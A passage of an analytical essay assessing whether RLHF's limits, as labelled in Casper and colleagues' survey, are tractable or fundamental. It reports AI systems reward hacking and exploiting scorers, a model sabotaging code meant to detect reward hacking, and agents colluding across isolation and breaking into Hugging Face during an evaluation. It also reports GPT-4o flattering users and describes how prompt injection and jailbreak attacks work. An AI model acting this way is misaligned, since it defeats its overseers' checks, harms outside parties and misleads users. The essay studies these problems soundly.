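If the comparison holds, the same mathematics describes tasks that are too difficult for humans to evaluate, which the survey calls fundamental. In that case the evaluator has the whole log and still can't work out what it means, so showing her more won't help. One theorem would then cover both a tractable problem and a fundamental one. The two problems differ in whether developers can give evaluators what they lack, which depends on people and tools, while the theorem simply assumes that evaluators lack it.

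Switching to DPO wouldn't be enough either, because Lang and colleagues show that the first theorem's problems also arise there.

### Whether RLHF's failures are "computational necessities"

*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025), a workshop position paper, makes the boldest claim of this kind. It describes an "alignment trilemma": no RLHF system can represent diverse human values, be computationally feasible to train, and be robust against attacks and changing conditions all at once. It calls RLHF's failures, including sycophancy and the amplification of bias, "computational necessities" rather than "engineering accidents". If the trilemma holds, many problems that the survey calls tractable are symptoms of a limit that better methodology could not remove.

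Much depends on their definitions. They call a policy π "ε-representative" if

| average over people of *V*ₕ(π) − estimated value of π | ≤ ε

where *V*ₕ(π) is the value that person *h* places on the policy. This limits the error in an estimate of the population's average. It doesn't measure disagreement. Suppose 90 people in 100 value a policy at 10 and the other ten value it at −40. The average is 5, and a reward model that estimates 5 makes the policy perfectly representative, although it is a disaster for one person in ten. A policy that everyone hates is also representative, as long as the reward model correctly predicts that they hate it.

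The definition therefore misses what Sahoo and colleagues set out to describe. Their opening example is an answer that evaluators in San Francisco find helpful and evaluators in Tokyo find harmful. The average of the two groups' opinions can be exactly right and still hide their disagreement. The gap that Chakraborty and colleagues define suits this problem better because they calculate it separately for each group.

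An average can also be estimated from a relatively small sample. If each person scores one fixed policy between 0 and 1, standard sampling theory shows that about 18,500 people chosen at random are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. That number is the same for a town and for the whole world, and it is far below the 10 million to 100 million samples that Sahoo and colleagues write would be needed for true global representation. Training is harder than this because developers have to compare many policies in many situations, not because the population is large.

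Their definition of robustness uses an average too. A policy is robust if its average value to people stays above some minimum under nearly all disturbances, but the definition doesn't set that minimum. If the minimum is low enough, a chatbot that politely declines every request could be robust, representative and easy to train. A valid theorem would need another condition to exclude such cases, such as requiring the policy to be useful.

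Sahoo and colleagues say that they prove the trilemma, but the first version of the paper gives it as an "informal" statement followed by a discussion of each pair of goals. They present this lower bound on the number of operations without deriving it:

κ × 2^*d* / ( ε² × *n* × δ )

Here *d* is the number of dimensions of context that affect people's judgements, and δ is the permitted chance of failing the robustness test. The paper doesn't explain κ where it states the bound. If *n* is the population size, as elsewhere in the paper, the bound falls as the population grows, but the paper argues that larger populations make alignment harder.

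The factor 2^*d* matters most. With 50 yes-or-no features of context, such as whether the user is a child or the question is medical, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. A developer who had to learn a separate preference for every combination could never finish. But if each feature raised or lowered an answer's value by a fixed amount, she would need to learn only 51 numbers, one for each feature plus a starting value. Real preferences are more complicated than that, but much less complicated than 10¹⁵ unrelated preferences. How much structure they have is an empirical question, and Sahoo and colleagues themselves recommend research on structured models of value that would replace the exponential growth with something more manageable.

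The paper is also more cautious later on than at its start. It describes its calculations as "complexity sketches" that may overstate the resources needed in particular settings, and it says that it hasn't tested where current systems fall relative to the limits. It also says that current RLHF leaves "vast room for improvement before hitting theoretical limits". This is hard to reconcile with the claim about necessity. If today's systems are far from the limit, the limit can't explain why they flatter users or ignore minorities, and better methods might reduce both problems considerably.

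Sahoo and colleagues offer three ways to relax the trilemma. Developers can represent a core of about 30 values based on human rights instead of every cultural preference. They can defend against perhaps 100 realistic threats instead of every conceivable one. Or they can accept enormous training requirements for a few critical systems, such as a medical model trained on a billion samples. Each option involves a tradeoff, and the first two require someone to decide whose values or which threats to leave out. But a developer could choose any of them and still be using RLHF.

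## Predictions behind the labels and how they have held up

Where there is no proof either way, both of the survey's labels are predictions. Casper and colleagues predict that the problems they call tractable can be fixed within RLHF and that the ones they call fundamental cannot.

These forecasts are hard to test. One working fix within RLHF would show that a problem was tractable and refute the label "fundamental." Years of failure would make "fundamental" more plausible, but they wouldn't refute "tractable," because a fix might still come. People can therefore hold on to either label through a long run of failures.

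Dates for the expected fixes would help, but the survey gives none. Suppose one researcher expects a fix for mode collapse within two years and another within 40. Both would call the problem tractable, but only the first would advise a company to wait for the fix. Casper and colleagues could fairly reply that they wrote that developers "could" address these problems and made no claim about when. They also expected parts of the survey to become outdated, since they urge policymakers and researchers to invest in this work "even as specific technical claims are superseded by future developments".

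### Whether RLHF will teach deception

Sam Marks, who later co-wrote the survey, objected in 2022 to someone else's forecast about RLHF. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had written that RLHF was "actively harmful to avoiding AI doom". Marks pieced together an argument from Wentworth's comments, and presented it as his best guess at what Wentworth meant:

1. RLHF trains a system only to do things that look good to its reviewers.
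2. The system will therefore learn to hide its faults.
3. Researchers will conclude that alignment is solved or was never a serious problem, and this misplaced confidence makes a catastrophe more likely.

Marks replied that the second step is an empirical claim. Whether a system learns to deceive depends on how hard it is to deceive the reviewers, to do the task properly, and to evaluate the result, and on how the system generalises from its training. Wentworth seemed to think that deceiving people would be so much easier than doing the task that the other factors hardly mattered, but Marks thought this was far from certain.

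The same kind of training can reward honesty on one task and deception on another, depending on how often the system can do the task and how often fakes fool the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator approves all correct work, rejects honest failures, and falls for 10% of fakes. If a system can do a task correctly 90% of the time, honest effort wins approval nine times as often as faking, so training favours honest effort. If it can do the task only 2% of the time, faking wins approval five times as often. With a better evaluator who falls for only 1% of fakes, honest effort would win approval twice as often as faking even on that harder task.

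The calculation leaves out generalisation. Marks expected AI systems to try deception long before they were good at it, so people would catch the early attempts and give them negative feedback. He found it plausible that the systems would then generalise correctly, but also that they wouldn't.

Marks distinguished two kinds of deception. A system can mislead people because its reward is wrong, as the robotic hand did, without any concept of deception. A system might also acquire a goal of its own and behave well in training to protect that goal. Marks conceded that RLHF was useless against the second kind. He defended it as one method that might work alongside others, such as AI assistants for the evaluators or interpretability tools that penalise anything resembling deception.

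### Is checking easier than doing?

Much of this dispute depends on whether people can evaluate work more easily than they can produce it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, listed the claim that they can as one of five reasons for optimism. He called it a very general principle and thought it held for alignment research too. He also had a modest goal, which was to align a system just capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people could, and leave the remaining problems to it.

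Wentworth disagreed, and argued with Paul Christiano about whether people could safely delegate alignment research to AI systems. He expected that of all possible ten-page documents that would look like good alignment proposals to a human reviewer, only an exponentially small share would actually be good, because being good is a further complicated condition.

Another participant illustrated a similar idea with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a promising proposal picked at random has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being correct. Even if five years of scrutiny by Christiano cut the promising proposals to 2¹⁵⁰, the chance would still be one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵.

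Christiano pointed out that the argument applies equally to human authors. If it were sound, almost everything people wrote that looked like good alignment research would be persuasive and wrong, which he thought was "kind of true and kind of not true". Wentworth answered that human authors can inspect the reasoning that produced their proposals, so they don't have to judge them by appearance. An AI system, he argued, could reason so differently from us that faking a sensible train of thought would be easier for it than following one.

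The weakness of the counting argument is that nobody picks proposals at random. A model trained on human research will produce some kinds of proposal far more often than others, and the count doesn't show which kinds. The dispute therefore returns to Marks's question about generalisation.

Christiano summarised the view he was rejecting as the claim that evaluation isn't easier than generation until evaluators are nearly perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was a crux. It is useful for judging the survey's labels because the two views predict different results from improving evaluators. If Christiano is right, each improvement should make the trained system somewhat better, so developers can make steady progress on tasks that are difficult to evaluate. If Wentworth is right, better evaluators will help very little until the last errors are gone, and "fundamental" is a good description of the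 problem.

The answer may differ between fields. Christiano thought that people find it much easier to recognise good work in mathematics, physics and computer science than to produce it. Wentworth thought this was true only in fields that already had precise formulations of their main concepts, which alignment research lacked. Another participant doubted that it was true even of cryptography, because people had spent most of their effort learning which attacks a good cipher must resist, and still couldn't prove that the standard ciphers were secure.

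### "Mundane engineering" and its limits

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4's behaviour should change some forecasts of how hard alignment would be. He was addressing researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI.

Barnett separated two problems. One is specifying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. The other is making an AI system care about that function. He thought MIRI's researchers had originally expected both to be hard. He also thought GPT-4 had come close to solving the first, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answer. MIRI replied, in Barnett's admittedly rough summary, that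 making an AI care had always been the hard part.

A commenter sketched how the argument between the two sides might continue. One side says that no one knows how to align an arbitrarily powerful system that pursues consistent goals. The other accepts this, but points out that developers already direct AI systems to low-impact tasks "by treating it as a mundane engineering problem". The first side then predicts that this engineering will fail once systems make plans that humans can't supervise.

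Both sides can accept everything that has happened so far. In the usual formula for revising a belief,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | engineering keeps working) / P(evidence | it will break down)

Suppose a chatbot answers politely and follows instructions. If both sides had given that a 95% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Barnett's case has some force because he claims that the two sides made different predictions about a system's grasp of human values.

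A similar exchange under Marks's post shows that even a successful repair can be ambiguous. One commenter imagined a chatbot that misleads customers about a product. Training a system like GPT-3 to stop would probably make it more honest, but a system that understood its situation and had its own goals would learn to hide its intentions better. The two results look the same to an overseer who sees only the chatbot's answers.

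Some evidence could still distinguish between the two forecasts. Another commenter on the "mundane engineering" exchange suggested checking whether techniques carry over between scales. Developers can test methods before the stakes are high only if the methods that work on large systems also work on small and medium ones. Researchers can also have a weak evaluator oversee a stronger system on questions whose answers they know but the evaluator doesn't. Widening the gap in ability between the evaluator and the system would show whether oversight gets worse gradually or fails suddenly.

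Testing these predictions against existing systems has limits. Someone who predicts that RLHF will break down, but doesn't say at what level of capability, can always claim that the breakdown will come with the next, more capable system. Predictions of steady progress can't be tested on systems that don't exist yet, and pessimists mainly fear that the first such breakdown would be too serious to learn from.

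### The perceptron precedent

In a well-known case from the history of neural networks, people interpreted a limit too broadly. A perceptron, in its simplest form, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that such machines have strict limits.

The simplest case has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and asks the perceptron to output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t*, this requires

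*w*₁ > *t*,  *w*₂ > *t*,  *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*,  and *t* ≥ 0

The first two conditions make *w*₁ + *w*₂ greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the third can't hold, and no amount of training will find weights that work. But a network with an extra layer can do it. One unit detects "at least one", another detects "both", and the output subtracts the second from the first.

Minsky and Papert knew about networks with more layers, but guessed that extending their study to these networks would be fruitless. Many readers took the proofs as evidence against neural networks in general, although historians disagree about how much the book caused the decline in research that followed. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a practical way to train networks with several layers, and today's language models build on that work.

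Readers could make the same mistake with "Humans cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well" by extending it from unaided evaluators to people who have AI assistants. But the precedent shows only that such an extension can be wrong. Mathematicians proved in the 19th century that nobody can trisect every angle with a compass and an unmarked ruler. People who need to trisect an angle use another tool, and the survey likewise recommends using something other than RLHF for fundamental problems.

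### Four labels since 2023

Three years of further work allow a rough check of four of the survey's forecasts. The table lists two verdicts on each, one based on whether developers have reduced the problem and the other on whether they have eliminated it.

| Problem | Survey's label | Reduced? | Eliminated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that adversaries can exploit | Tractable | Yes, partly through safeguards outside RLHF | No |
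| Mode collapse | Tractable | Yes, in experiments | No |
| Tasks too difficult for humans to evaluate | Fundamental | Partly, where researchers know the right answers | No |
| Reward hacking | Fundamental | Yes, on some developers' tests | No |

On this record, the two tractable problems look much like the two fundamental ones. All four have shrunk in at least some settings, and none has gone away.

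Four cases out of 23 are too few to validate or refute the whole classification. Coin tosses would label all four correctly one time in 16. These four also happen to be the cases with good experiments. Some of the evidence comes from training that isn't RLHF by the survey's definition, so it shows what happened to a problem but not what RLHF could have done about it.

### Attacks on models

Casper and colleagues expected robust optimisation to address adversarial attacks, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

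Developers have made both kinds of attack harder. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They trained these classifiers on examples that a model had generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected version of Claude and 4.4% against the protected version. The classifiers add a safeguard of the kind that the survey recommends for *fundamental* problems, but they didn't make the model itself more robust.

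Training has helped too. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) describes how Anthropic showed Claude injected instructions in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewarded it for refusing to follow them. Together with improved safeguards, this reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 to about 1%, which Anthropic said was still a meaningful risk. An agent that visits thousands of pages a day gives attackers many chances, and a single success is enough for them. The training rewarded a specified behaviour, and Anthropic's description doesn't establish that the reward came from a model of human approval.

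Low attack success rates can also reflect weak tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had stopped almost all attacks in their original tests. When the researchers tailored attacks to each defence, they broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The defences included training methods, filters and special prompts.

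Few people who work on the problem now expect to eliminate it. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent before outsiders did, then trained the agent against the attacks it found. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). SQL injection is an older attack in which a database runs a user's text as a command. Programmers can prevent it by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model receives both as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. The agency therefore advised organisations to limit the damage a successful attack could do.

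Casper and colleagues were right to call the problem tractable if the word means that developers can reduce it, although much of the reduction came from outside RLHF. A leading developer and a national agency have come to doubt the stronger reading, that developers can eliminate it.

### Loss of variety

Mode collapse is a problem when people want a range of answers, though Casper and colleagues note that it can also be desirable. If a model is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes, it should answer "probably" every time rather than "yes" nine times and "no" once. But they cite work in which models trained with RLHF expressed a narrow range of political views. They expected developers to address the problem by training models to match a target distribution wherever variety mattered.

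Two years later, the loss of variety was still easy to find. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each. The 1,250 answers fell into two main groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. The models came from different companies, so a person who consults several may get less variety than she expects. This experiment doesn't isolate RLHF as the cause, since the models also learned from overlapping text.

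Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to the people who give the feedback. In *Verbalized Sampling*, they argue that evaluators prefer familiar text even when it is no better. Suppose the reward model learns this preference, so that

*r*(*x*) = true quality of *x* + α log( base probability of *x* )

where α measures how much evaluators like the familiar. Putting this reward into the usual formula for the trained policy gives

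new probability of *x* ∝ (base probability of *x*)^(1 + α/β) × exp( true quality of *x* / β )

The exponent is greater than 1, so training exaggerates the differences in the base model's probabilities. Suppose the base model produces two equally good jokes, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the trained model produces the first joke 92% of the time.

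The researchers' remedy, which needs no training, is to ask the model for several answers with the probability of each, and then choose among them. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly. The variety had therefore not disappeared from the model, but users who ask directly still don't get it.

Other researchers changed the training. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin and co-workers chose training pairs in which the preferred answer was good but rare and the rejected one was worse but common. Their models wrote stories that were 74.6% more diverse, at about the same quality. The method builds on DPO, so it falls outside the survey's definition of RLHF. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), by Li and co-workers, is a better test of the forecast because it keeps the reinforcement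 learning. It combines the reward for quality with a reward for answers that differ in meaning from the model's other answers. On five benchmarks of instruction-following and creative writing, this training produced better and more novel answers than training on quality alone did.

That is close to the prediction behind the label "tractable", because a change to the reward, within RLHF, reduces the problem without an obvious drawback. Such methods could work without companies adopting them, and a company whose customers mostly want one good answer has little reason to adopt them.

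### Judging difficult work

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and co-workers provided some of the clearest evidence for the survey's pessimism. They used RLHF to train language models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then asked people to judge the answers within three to ten minutes. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems.

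Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Wen and co-workers attributed the result to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less accurate once people optimise for it. Their experiment supports the step in Wentworth's argument that Marks had questioned, at least for moderately hard tasks and hurried evaluators. It doesn't show what would happen if evaluators had more time or better tools.

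*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) later tested one such tool. It asked people to judge claims about contested subjects such as COVID-19, on which many already had strong beliefs. Some consulted a single AI adviser, while others read a debate between two AI systems. Overall, debate improved accuracy by about 10% compared with the single adviser. The gain was smaller for sceptics (4.7%), who were more likely to be wrong, than for people with mainstream beliefs (15.2%).

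These participants were judging claims that experts could check. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They used AI models in both roles and measured the models' abilities with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if the overseer could use a chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next.

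| Task | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game about finding a hidden liar) | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The success rates fell further as the gap widened, as the pessimists expect. But they also depended heavily on the task, which suggests that developers could gain a good deal by choosing how to arrange the oversight. Measurements like these could help settle the dispute over "mundane engineering", but these results don't clearly favor either side. They also come from games between models, and human overseers might do better or worse.

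AI assistance therefore reduces the problem in some settings, and developers can use it within RLHF. No experiment comes near to eliminating the problem.

### Reward hacking in training and in use

Skalse and co-workers' 2022 optimism about avoiding reward hacking became harder to maintain as developers trained models on long programming tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had tried to exploit the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its runs on a second, broader set of tasks. METR suggested that the rates differed partly because the model could see the scoring code in the first set.

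METR also asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour matched its users' intentions, and it answered no every time. This bears on Barnett's two problems because the model could identify what people wanted, as he had said of GPT-4, but exploited the scoring anyway.

Developers have reduced reward hacking on their own tests. In *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), Anthropic reported that its new models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks that invited them. A company that trains against known shortcuts may still miss new ones, so an outsider can't tell from this figure how much reward hacking remains.

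Later that year, Anthropic's researchers studied whether learning to cheat leads a model to misbehave in other ways (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real training tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

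The researchers then tried to fix the model with RLHF on ordinary chat conversations. It behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted more independently. This is a small-scale version of the failure Wentworth feared, in which feedback improves the behavior reviewers see and leaves other behavior unchanged. More varied RLHF training worked better, which supports the survey's more hopeful view that better methodology can ease even a fundamental problem.

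Another remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still exploited them more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The experiment was artificial, because the researchers gave the model both the knowledge and the opportunity to exploit the tests. The rewards also came from automatic tests instead of human approval, so the result is more relevant to reward hacking in general than to reward hacking in RLHF.

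A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI described the events in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR published an independent investigation the same month. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

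The agents focused on the scorer at the expense of the task, as the survey's label would lead one to expect from systems under strong optimisation. But this happened in an evaluation, after at least some of their training was complete, and the score wasn't a prediction of human approval. Nobody can tell from the behaviour alone whether RLHF, automatic rewards or something else in the training produced it. The incident shows that reward hacking, in the broad sense, had not gone away by 2026 and could do harm outside the developer's own systems. It can't show that no form of RLHF would have prevented the behaviour, which is the prediction behind "fundamental".

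## The charge that both labels serve advocacy

The charge of rhetoric is that people choose the label that suits them when the evidence doesn't settle which is right. On this view, sceptics call a problem "fundamental" to persuade companies to slow down or funders to pay for other research. Developers call the same problem "engineering" to persuade everyone that development can continue.

No one seems to have published this charge against both sides, so the following version is a reconstruction:

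1. The evidence about many of RLHF's problems is compatible with either label.
2. People choose between the labels according to what they want others to do.
3. So a label reveals more about the speaker's aims than about RLHF.

The record since 2023 gives the first step some support, because two problems that the survey calls tractable have fared much like two that it calls fundamental. The second step is a claim about how people behave, which can be tested against their public statements.

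The charge is that people choose the label that suits their aims, whatever the facts. Showing that the labels persuade people wouldn't be enough to prove this. A doctor who calls a tumour aggressive hopes the patient will agree to treatment, but she may also be right about the tumour.

### Persuasive definitions and boundary-work

In "Persuasive Definitions" (1938), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described one way to persuade people with a label. Some words have an emotional charge as well as a descriptive meaning. A persuasive definition changes what such a word describes, usually by making a vague word more precise, without changing its emotional charge. The listener's approval or disapproval then applies to whatever the word now describes.

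*Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, from the French language laboratory ICAR, discusses Stevenson's example of two people talking about a friend. One points to his poor education, his conversation and his lack of subtlety, and concludes that he isn't cultured. The other replies that true culture is imaginative sensitivity, which the friend has in abundance. Neither has learned anything new about him, but the second speaker has redefined "cultured", a term of praise, so that it applies to him.

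"Fundamental" can work in the same way. In ordinary English it suggests that a problem is deep and serious. Casper and colleagues use it more precisely, for problems whose remedy lies outside RLHF, but a reader who sees "Fundamental Limitations" in their title may still take it in the ordinary, alarming sense. "Tractable" sounds reassuring, although a tractable problem in the survey's sense may be neither easy nor quick to fix. Stevenson thought people could use persuasive definitions without realising it, so this doesn't imply that Casper and colleagues set out to mislead anyone.

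Replacing "fundamental" with its definition shows how much of a claim's force comes from the word. "Reward hacking needs a remedy from outside RLHF" still sounds like a warning, but "The cost of good feedback needs a remedy from outside RLHF" sounds much weaker, because a developer will ask which other method provides expert judgement for free.

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) treated philosophers' long-standing question of what separates science from other activities as a practical problem for scientists. A well-placed boundary brought them authority and careers, denied both to people they considered pseudoscientists, and protected their research from political interference. Gieryn called the effort to draw it "boundary-work". One of his cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical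 and based on experiment when he contrasted it with religion, but theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he contrasted it with the work of engineers.

The boundary of RLHF also affects who gets work and authority. Problems inside it belong to the teams that already train models, while those outside it may belong to interpretability researchers, ethicists, lawyers or regulators. Each group therefore has a professional reason to draw the boundary so that problems fall within its own expertise.

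Gaining from a boundary doesn't make it wrong. Astronomers gain from excluding astrologers, but they are also right that astrology doesn't work. Tyndall's case is more suspicious because he changed his description of science depending on which rival he was arguing against.

### What advocates of restraint have said

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that governments should shut down large AI training runs, a far larger demand than a change of training method. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone.

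His technical claim is also wider than the survey's. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said developers can optimise a system for one thing and get another inside it. He doubted they could deal with this using gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all modern neural networks. "Maybe we need different methodology", he said. If he is right, replacing RLHF with AI feedback or automatic checks would not help, because those methods also use gradient descent. Someone who cites the survey's "fundamental" problems in support of Yudkowsky is therefore combining two different claims.

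The sociotechnical critics, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, also argue in their 2024 preprint that the field needs to stop building or relying on large general-purpose models. They accept that feedback training has improved language models in various ways, but call it "woefully insufficient" for safe and ethical AI. They use "fundamental limitations" mainly for conflicts between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For example, a chatbot that helps with every request will help with harmful ones, and one that avoids all risk may refuse to explain how to stop a program on a Linux computer. Unlike the survey's use of "fundamental", theirs doesn't depend on where the remedy lies.

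The critics make their own charge of rhetoric against the term "frontier models", which policymakers had begun to use for the most capable systems. They argue that it normalises flawed products and promotes "safety-washing", or making products look safer than they are. They add that proposals that begin with technology turn a social problem into a technical one and neglect democratic institutions. In Gieryn's terms, they accuse engineers of drawing the boundary around their own expertise. But the critics also ask safety researchers to engage more with AI ethics and governance, fields in which some of the critics work, so an objection based on professional interest would apply to their boundary too.

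Casper and colleagues ask for much less. They want companies to disclose information that bears on both tractable problems, such as finding evaluators and evaluating reward models, and fundamental ones, such as the trade-off between the richness and efficiency of feedback and the disagreement between people. Outsiders would need this information even if the survey had reversed every label. The case for disclosure therefore doesn't depend on calling any problem "fundamental", although the advice to avoid such problems or compensate for them does.

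### What people who stress engineering have said

Quintin Pope used the phrase "ordinary engineering challenges" for the problems of getting alignment techniques to work with new methods of making AI more capable, though it can sound like a dismissal of RLHF's limits. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he listed eleven unusual methods researchers had tried, such as using simulated evolution to design networks or training one network to optimise another. Most hadn't worked well, but he argued that those that had usually combined well with existing alignment techniques. For example, a network that had learned to optimise other networks could use the signal from RLHF, though developers might have to retrain it first. He did not claim that developers could easily remove sycophancy or make people better judges.

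Pope rejected Yudkowsky's view that alignment needs a new method. Yudkowsky had used ice cream as an example of training gone wrong. Evolution shaped human tastes long before ice cream existed, yet people love it. Pope replied that ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt had more children, so evolution produced brains that reward people for eating those nutrients. Ice cream triggers that reward, and someone who eats it learns to seek out more. The craving develops only if the person eats ice cream and gets the reward, so Pope advised against rewarding AI systems for bad actions.

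Pope admitted that this might not be easy, because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what they reward. This weakness leads to reward hacking, which the survey calls fundamental. Pope, who put the chance of doom at about 5%, could agree with the survey about reward models and still disagree about how worried to be.

Nora Belrose and Pope argued more broadly in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that developers can inspect and change everything inside a neural network, which parents and employers can't do with people. They estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%. But they were discussing the control of AI in general, so someone could accept both their estimate and all ten of the survey's "fundamental" labels by expecting other methods to succeed where RLHF fails. Belrose worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Pope was a doctoral student,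 so neither had an obvious company product to protect.

The companies' own statements don't follow the expected pattern either. In July 2023, the same month as the survey, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced its "superalignment" team. It wrote that techniques such as RLHF rely on people's ability to supervise AI and would not scale to superintelligence, which is close to calling the problem of difficult tasks fundamental. The announcement also helped OpenAI recruit researchers, so a developer can gain from a label that the charge assigns to its critics.

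### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

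OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, refine its training and let users choose among personalities. The post mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin".

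OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came on 2 May and gave much more detail. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Users who tried the model in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release and gave more weight to the users' reactions, which it called the wrong decision.

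Critics traced the problem to the earlier decision to train on approval at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected several of their responses in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025). Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, wrote that the company's use of user feedback would "inevitably lead to further issues like this one". A model rewarded for solving mathematics problems might cheat by finding answers that are only technically correct, which he could accept. But he thought a model that learns from users' reactions would look for weaknesses in users' minds. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, thought including any thumbs-up data was risky.

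A simple calculation shows how both explanations can be true. Imagine that training combines two scores, with *w* as the weight on users' ratings:

Reward = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × user score

In an invented example, a candid answer gets 7 from the main reward and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 4 and 9. If *w*, the weight on user ratings, is 0.2, the candid answer wins by 6.6 to 5.0. If *w* is 0.5, the flattering one wins by 6.5 to 6.0. OpenAI's account is about the weight, while the critics' account is about why users gave flattery a 9. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

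The table compares the two accounts.

| Fact | OpenAI's second explanation | Critics' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| This update was worse than earlier ones | New rewards weakened the main one | Incomplete without OpenAI's detail about the new reward |
| The model became flattering, and not faulty in some other way | Users' ratings can favour agreement | People reward what pleases them |
| The test with users looked good | The test lacked the right measures | The test measured approval, which training had also rewarded |
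| OpenAI released the model despite testers' doubts | It trusted users' reactions more | No explanation, since this was a management decision |
| ChatGPT had encouraged some users' delusions before the update | No explanation | Earlier training had also rewarded approval |

OpenAI's explanation better accounts for the timing and the decision to release, while the critics' explanation better accounts for the direction of the change and the earlier cases, which Mowshowitz took from press reports. OpenAI and the critics largely agree on the mechanism, since OpenAI wrote that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

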